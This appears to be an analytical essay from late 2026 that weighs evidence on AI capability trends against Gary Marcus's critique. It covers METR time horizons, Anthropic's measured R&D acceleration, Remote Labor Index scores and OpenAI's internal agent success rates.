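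OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has a horizon of about two hours on METR's current tasks. If the best horizon had kept to the older trend from there, doubling every 207 days (about seven months), it would have been about six and a half hours when Anthropic announced Mythos. On the newer trend, doubling every 105 days, it would have been about 21 hours. METR's estimate for Mythos was around 17 hours, far above the older trend and slightly below the newer one. Someone who learned the seven-month figure in 2025 and had not checked the graph since would have had good reason to be startled.

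The trend that Marcus says Mythos followed had already steepened before Mythos appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

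Whether Mythos was on trend also depends on the success rate used. In the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, the 50% horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every 113 days, which is ordinary. The 80% horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every 43 days, which looks much more like a jump.

By November, scores were also available for models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that progress then continued at its old pace. The internal models make that hard to argue. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in its report on the model Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 times after adding newer internal models.

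A step and a steeper slope have very different consequences. If Anthropic made one large advance, all its later models might be better by a fixed amount, but they would go on improving at the old rate. If it had found a faster way to make advances, the gap would keep widening. To see how far the data can separate the two, dprkay redrew METR's chart with different baselines:

| How dprkay drew the lines | Result |
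|---|---|
| A jump at Mythos, and a new slope from then on | New slope 1.63 times the old |
| The same jump, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | New slope 1.69 times the old |
| No Mythos models at all | Recent slope of 34.8 points a year |

Leaving out Mythos makes recent progress look faster, because the Mythos models improved by only 27 to 29 points a year. dprkay suspects that the smaller Opus models were catching up, partly by training on Mythos's output. Two of the internal models were less than two points above public models from the same dates, or about three weeks of progress, so most of what the internal data add probably comes from the newest internal models. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached double the old pace only recently.

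The trend does not return to the old slope under any of these choices. In May, Marcus could reasonably argue that Mythos fitted the industry's recent trend, but by November it looked more like an early point on a steeper one, at least at Anthropic.

### The trillion pound baby

The baby in Marcus's comparison doubles in weight in its first four months. At that rate it would pass a trillion pounds at age 12.

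The comparison to a baby's weight works because everyone knows roughly how much an adult weighs, so we know the baby's weight will double only four or five times. The longest time horizon on METR's graph doubled almost 15 times between GPT-2 and Mythos, and nobody knows how many more times it will double.

Hardly anyone serious believes the horizon can double forever, but most of the forecasts that worry people need only a few more doublings. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every 105 days, it doubles about three and a half times in a year and reaches 178 hours, slightly more than a working month. After two years it reaches roughly 1,980 hours, or a full working year. If it doubles every seven months instead, it reaches about 52 hours after one year and roughly 170 after two.

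To show that there is nothing to fear in those two years, Marcus would need a limit that takes effect within them. He names several possible limits, but he qualifies each with "might" or "may" and doesn't say when any would take effect. They would also affect different things. If formal checking fails on less formal problems, progress outside software will suffer, but METR's graph could keep rising. If hallucination persists, the 99% horizon may stall while the 50% horizon grows. Tuning models to benchmarks would at first make the graph rise faster than real ability, and would slow its rise only when the easy gains ran out.

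Shortages of energy or chips are the most direct threat to the doubling. METR looked for limits of this kind at Anthropic in the autumn and saw no sign that computing power, data or algorithms would become a significant bottleneck in the following 12 months. It changed its view several times as it learned more, and was not confident in its conclusion.

Spending shows some signs of strain. dprkay noted that the OpenAI researchers who used AI agents most were each spending $7,500 a day on them by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier, and thought that only a few more doublings were affordable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put the October figure at $23,000, at list prices. dprkay also suspects that reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise on problems and learn from their scores, already uses so much of training compute that its share may not be able to double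 again. These are more plausible causes of an early slowdown than anything in Marcus's essay, but neither had visibly slowed progress by November.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The strongest evidence against an imminent slowdown is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal figures on training and computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They found that Anthropic's scores on the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the relation between AECI scores and time horizons still holds, a doubling time of about four months would fall to about two.

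The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research but considers that number very uncertain. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

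METR also says its estimate may be too high because the AECI favours tasks that a program can check, because factors other than AI contributed, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The estimate may instead be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because AECI gains have sometimes understated gains in practical use.

The slow early years matter most for Marcus's argument. Naam argues that if Anthropic began behind its rivals, some of its later speed was only catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano for the view that higher spending explains much of the rest. A company can double its own pace in this way without the industry's frontier moving any faster.

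Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the report favours an explanation unrelated to AI, but that explanation is blacked out. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

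Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this situation, which applies when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

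Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better models that make research faster still. Her calculation, which she calls the naive extrapolation, leads to superintelligence within a year. Marcus's warning applies more strongly to this calculation than to METR's graph. The graph was based on six years of fairly regular doublings, whereas the calculation extends a change of pace that METR measured over one year, at one company, with a wide margin of error. Still, Cotra's argument at least describes a mechanism for continued growth, unlike an extrapolation of a baby's weight.

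### The public trend and the other companies

METR's 20 November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models and adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

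Going from 16 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.3 doublings, or a little under five months at that pace, so the new figure is about what the trend implied for September. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed. The new figure does rule out the most extreme possibility in the jump analysis, which its author had considered unlikely. If horizons had doubled every month from 87 hours, they would have been on course to exceed five working years by the end of 2026. Forty hours is well above the 24 that Cotra forecast in January for the end of the year, and well below the 100 or more that she guessed in March.

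A doubling time of 3.6 months is only slightly shorter than the earlier four months, so the trend had continued. The pace of progress across the public models had clearly not doubled. Anthropic's unreleased models may explain the difference, or the company's speed-up may have been partly catching up.

OpenAI's figures also show steady growth. According to iXBT, the company's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about a sixth faster than Epoch's 14. OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks unaided. In March they succeeded on 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they succeeded on 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months, though researchers may have changed the kinds of work they gave to agents.

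Google DeepMind has published a similar chart of how often AI completes its internal tasks, but Naam notes that the chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether progress there has sped up.

### Two trillion dollars by 2030

Marcus's own example of the fallacy was a prediction that Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030. In the spring, Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

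By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate so far in 2026. He attributes the acceleration to Anthropic, which had been growing faster than OpenAI, becoming a larger share of the total. That shift could make total revenue grow faster even if neither company's growth rate increased. He leaves open whether Anthropic can maintain close to tenfold growth once it makes up most of that revenue.

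At tenfold growth a year, a company with revenue of $200 million in 2026 would reach $2 trillion in 2030. At threefold growth, it would need revenue of about $25 billion in 2026 to get there. Marcus has good reason to doubt even threefold growth for four straight years, but someone who expects growth to slow from tenfold to threefold is not assuming that growth will continue unimpaired.

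## Whether the result carries over to other work

METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so Marcus is right that the graph does not measure general intelligence. METR also says on its web page that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

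Marcus also expects the techniques behind Mythos to work best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. If he is right, AI should improve more slowly at most other kinds of work than at METR's tasks. Researchers have measured AI on enough other work to test this, at least roughly.

### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. METR ran almost no new experiments and instead chose benchmarks that had published scores for many models and some information on how long the tasks take people. It then fitted the same kind of falling curve as on its own graph. Where it had only a model's overall score, it assumed the curve was as steep as for its software tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. METR warns that this estimate can be badly wrong when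 the horizon is far from the length of a typical task in the benchmark.

Science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of that group, at about 100 minutes and doubling about every four months. On tasks that required operating websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. That gap is five to seven doublings, so at four months each, computer use was about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

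In 2025, a model with a 100-minute time horizon on software tasks had a horizon at least 40 times shorter on office work done on a screen, but the two horizons were growing at roughly similar rates.

Most of this is still compatible with Marcus's explanation, because mathematics, science questions and programming contests all have answers that a program can check. METR also had very little data on fields with short horizons, so it could not tell whether those would catch up or stagnate. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that none of the benchmarks covered.

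A lawyer who replied to Marcus offered a case from outside this group, reporting that scores on a private legal benchmark had risen with each release in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, although the models ran no code and used no tools. If so, code interpreters and harnesses can't explain the gains. There is also no formal check for a good legal argument. Training on checkable problems may still have helped by improving the models' general reasoning, but that would mean skill gained in mathematics and programming had carried over to law, which Marcus gives little reason to expect. The result is hard to assess because only the lawyer knows the questions and how strictly the answers were marked.

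### The forecast for freelance work

Marcus's forecast about the Remote Labor Index is a better test, because he chose the benchmark himself and predicted in advance that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%.

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, introduced the index in October 2025. Its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done for clients on Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large ones pull the averages up to 28.9 hours and about $633. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) describes one of the public examples, a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, on which the freelancer reported spending 60 hours.

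The agent gets the client's brief and the files the freelancer had. Three human reviewers then compare its work on each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 4%. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, a later Anthropic model than Mythos Preview. The figure for Fable 5 was at first 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that reviewers had been able to score before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent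 of freelance jobs*. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

Scale Labs' leaderboard has Fable 5 in first place but no Mythos model, so Marcus's forecast has not been tested directly. It was probably right about the 20%, because Mythos Preview came out between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, and a score between theirs would be from 4% to 16%. It is unclear whether the score would have been under 10%.

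His forecast held only narrowly, though. Fable 5's score of 15.8% is about 38 of the 240 projects, and 48 would have made 20%. If we treat the projects as a random sample of such work, the margin of error is between four and five percentage points either way, which just reaches 20%. The best score had also risen more than sixfold in less than a year. Another rise like the one from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 would take it past 30%, so the forecast was safe for Mythos but would probably fail for models released a few months later.

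Some of the rise came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July the Center for AI Safety was running the models in Claude Code and Codex with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The longer time limit and extra software can't explain the whole rise, since Opus 4.5 already had them and scored under 4%. They also can't explain why Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold, though the larger budget may have helped a little.

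When Fable 5 failed a project, its work often fell well short. It redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but the prongs were crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety says a client would have rejected all three of the Fable 5 projects it shows as examples. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a shapeless block.

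### Why the score was so low, and what its rise means

Marcus describes the RLI as the "percent of online tasks a bot can do", which is too broad. Reviewers have to be able to see or hear the finished work, so the projects lean heavily towards design, video, animation and audio. Models were generally weaker at these than at text. Brand and Burnham compared the index with two other tests of paid digital work outside programming, three months before Marcus wrote his essay:

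| Test | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |

On GDPval, OpenAI's own test, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in 74% of cases. Someone who wanted to alarm people in May could have chosen that figure as easily as Marcus chose the RLI. The scores aren't directly comparable, since APEX-Agents has an AI mark answers against a list of requirements, and its tasks are deliberately hard for models. But they show that progress had already reached well beyond software, and that a forecast about "online tasks" depends heavily on which tasks one picks.

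The table also suggests that hours are a poor guide to difficulty outside programming, because the seven-hour tasks have a much higher score than the two-hour ones. The Center for AI Safety checked this by grouping the RLI's projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, and found that a model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. The Center concluded that it couldn't calculate a sensible time horizon for the RLI.

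This supports Marcus against anyone who reads "16 hours" as 16 hours of work in general, and it supports the complaint he and Davis made about the axis in 2025, at least for creative work. The evidence is a little thin, since GPT-5.5 passed only 15 projects and Fable 5 about 38, and these are divided among several groups. With numbers that small, a modest decline with project length could easily go undetected, though one as steep as the decline on METR's tasks would be harder to miss.

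The same results give much less support to Marcus's idea that progress depends on formal checking. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge, which opened the files and assessed them as a client would. The researchers adjusted the judge to agree with people on older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% where human reviewers gave 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% where they gave 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. If even a purpose-built AI judge can't reliably tell good work from bad, a company can't easily train a model by having a program mark thousands of attempts. The models' scores rose quickly despite this difficulty.

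One possible explanation is that coding skill helps with a lot of work that doesn't look like coding. An agent can write a script that builds a 3D model or edits a video, and the Center ran its agents in coding tools. If Fable 5 improved this way, then better programming did carry over to design, but it would carry over less to jobs that don't involve producing a file.

### Films and physical jobs

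METR's 2025 study includes results relevant to Marcus's example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot, though they come from models older than Mythos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If its score kept falling at that rate, it would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. On another benchmark, with videos up to an hour long, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only about 10% between the shortest and longest videos.

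The length of the film is therefore unlikely to stop a model. METR suspects that longer videos aren't much harder because the questions stay the same length and usually need only a few moments from the video. Marcus asks for a discussion of the plot, which requires deciding which events matter and why a character acted as she did. A model could answer most short questions correctly without being able to do this. The results make his example look weaker than it did in 2022, but they don't settle whether a model can discuss a plot in this way.

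Watching a film is also an odd example to compare with a time horizon. It takes two hours because the film is that long, not because following it is as hard as two hours of programming.

Marcus has a stronger case on physical work, where he expected no meaningful improvement from Mythos. In its January note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The same model's horizon on METR's software tasks was two to three hours, or 60 to 90 times as long. Coffee-making would reach that level in about two years if it improved as fast as computer use, or in about ten if it improved only as fast as Tesla's driving system.

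The coffee and driving results both predate Mythos, so they show how far AI lagged at physical work beforehand but can't show whether Mythos changed that. The RLI can't show this either, because it excludes projects that involve physical labour. But Marcus's forecast doesn't depend on AI staying poor at physical work for long. He claims only that AI will be able to do few whole jobs "for now", and a model that can write excellent software still can't do most of a nurse's shift.

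### From test tasks to real projects

METR's results may not carry over fully even to ordinary software work. METR calls its tasks "low-context", meaning that they require no prior knowledge of a particular program. Suppose a payroll system miscalculates overtime. The programmer who maintains it might know which file to open and fix the fault in 20 minutes, while a capable newcomer might spend three hours because they first have to learn how the system works. METR times newcomers, so it would count this as a three-hour task. If a model with a three-hour horizon fixed the fault, it would save the maintainer only 20 minutes.

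Real work is also harder to define. Lee notes that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that the goal can change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. One reader of Marcus's essay similarly wrote that the hard part is often knowing which problem matters or when the stated problem is wrong. METR's tasks leave out nearly all of this so that a computer can score them.

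In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin considers the differences between the benchmark's tasks and real ones a reason to disregard most of the benchmark. He cites differences that METR's researchers had listed themselves. The agent never has to work with or compete against anyone, it rarely has to be careful with a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. The agent's surroundings change only when it changes them. METR's researchers had rated most of their tasks on 16 such features, which they called messiness factors. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result.

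Marcus's 30% figure comes from the original paper, written when the best models had horizons of an hour or two. It is good evidence that messy tasks were harder for those models, but it doesn't show whether models improved more slowly on such tasks, which matters more for the trend. If messiness cuts every model's horizon to a fifth, the horizon on messy work will double just as often but stay a little over two doublings behind.

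Witkin also objects that models may have seen some of the answers. About a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. He traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used, and found that eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Barry's check on newer models gives the objection some support, since leaving out the public tasks shortened most of their 80% horizons. Unlike messiness, earlier exposure could affect the slope, because newer models may have trained on more of the public material.

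The complaint about the human timings is less damaging. METR had only about three successful attempts per task, mostly from people in its staff's professional networks, and it paid them by the hour. Witkin argues that hourly pay rewarded slowness, although METR also paid bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Slow timings would overstate every model's horizon by a similar amount and barely change the slope. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since the doubling time hardly changed when the human times were treated as uncertain.

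In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested whether AI could do his own work tasks, and it failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, then tested models on a larger set of jobs that Epoch does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves and meet the standards Epoch sets for people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the marking criteria on average. This result isn't directly comparable with Ho's because the tasks and scoring had changed, and a report that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still be useless to whoever asked for it. Still, the best models did most of what Epoch asked on tasks that involve plenty of context and have no program to mark them.

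### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published how often agents succeed at tasks their own staff give them. In November, Naam used these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to calculate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting capability-index scores into METR's hours would give 80% horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI and about six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

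This is close to the best evidence Marcus could have, because it comes from software and machine-learning work, where he concedes that Mythos is strong, but the ratios compare two different kinds of hours.

In the method OpenAI described in September, an AI agent classifies whether each session succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. The tasks are whatever OpenAI's researchers wanted done in a codebase they know, and task length is an estimate of how long a person would have taken. METR, by contrast, gives an agent complete instructions and a scoring program, and times people where it can. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how fast its own researchers would work, the overtime repair in the payroll example would count as 20 minutes at OpenAI and three hours at METR.

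Naam acknowledges this difference and says a specialist may be up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmers. Dividing his ratios by ten leaves ratios of about 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google, if Google estimates task lengths the same way. These are still large, but smaller than the ratio between METR's 50% and 80% horizons for the same model.

Naam also reached sixteen minutes by raising OpenAI's figure, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and agents' tools sometimes fail. This adjustment matters a good deal at a success rate of 80%. If 15% of all requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam says that different assumptions about this barely affect his conclusions. The nine-hour and six-hour figures in his comparison are no more certain, because METR did not measure them. They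 come from extending a relationship between two scores to models that don't have both.

Measuring the horizon at 80% success also makes progress look slow. OpenAI reports that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups and fit METR's formula to them, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours and 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. These are rough estimates from four percentages, and the 80% horizons are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than any in the data. But they show how Naam can find slow growth in the same months in which agents more than doubled their success rate on the longest tasks.

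OpenAI's numbers may also overstate what the agents can do. In September it reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene at least once. Its November figures are for work that agents finished alone, but researchers choose which tasks to give them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) relays the company's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will give them more of it, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. Researchers may also try harder tasks, which would lower the rate. Either way, the March and October tasks are different, which weakens Naam's claim that the gap is growing as much as it weakens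 OpenAI's evidence of progress.

The success rates by type of work fit poorly with Marcus's critique. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, but 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. The highest rate, 79%, was for monitoring training runs, which takes more patience than invention. If agents were good mainly at things a program can check, coding should have come first. The comparison is not quite fair, because the coding tasks may have been longer and people are more easily satisfied with a memo than with a program that has to run.

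Some OpenAI researchers told the company that agents still lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close checking. Those who worked on pre-training GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

### How far Naam's figures change the picture

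Naam's article has influenced non-specialists. The commentator Richard Hanania used its main chart to answer a critic who argued that trends on METR's graph and similar measures imply very short timelines. Hanania was right to treat the chart as a warning against reading those trends as forecasts about real work, though the chart alone can't show that real progress is slow.

The strongest evidence against Naam's view is METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic, which came out before his article. Naam objects to its redactions. Forecasters have also underestimated AI's effect, the opposite of the error he describes. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to two.

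Measuring how much time people save, rather than task length, is a better way to compare tests with real work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this in late November. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that adapts an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial was small, and its single task had an obvious score, so it probably favours AI. Even so, it suggests that the better model saved researchers several hours of a working day, which a success rate doesn't measure.

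Marcus's narrow claim has held up well. Nobody can convert 16 hours on METR's tasks into 16 hours of design, law or nursing, or even of an OpenAI researcher's work, and his forecast for the RLI was very likely correct. His belief that the gains would stay mostly in work whose answers a program can check has held up less well. Fable 5 passed about six times as many freelance projects as the best agent had the previous October, and people still have to judge those projects. AI started further behind in other digital work than in software, but it has been improving quickly there too.
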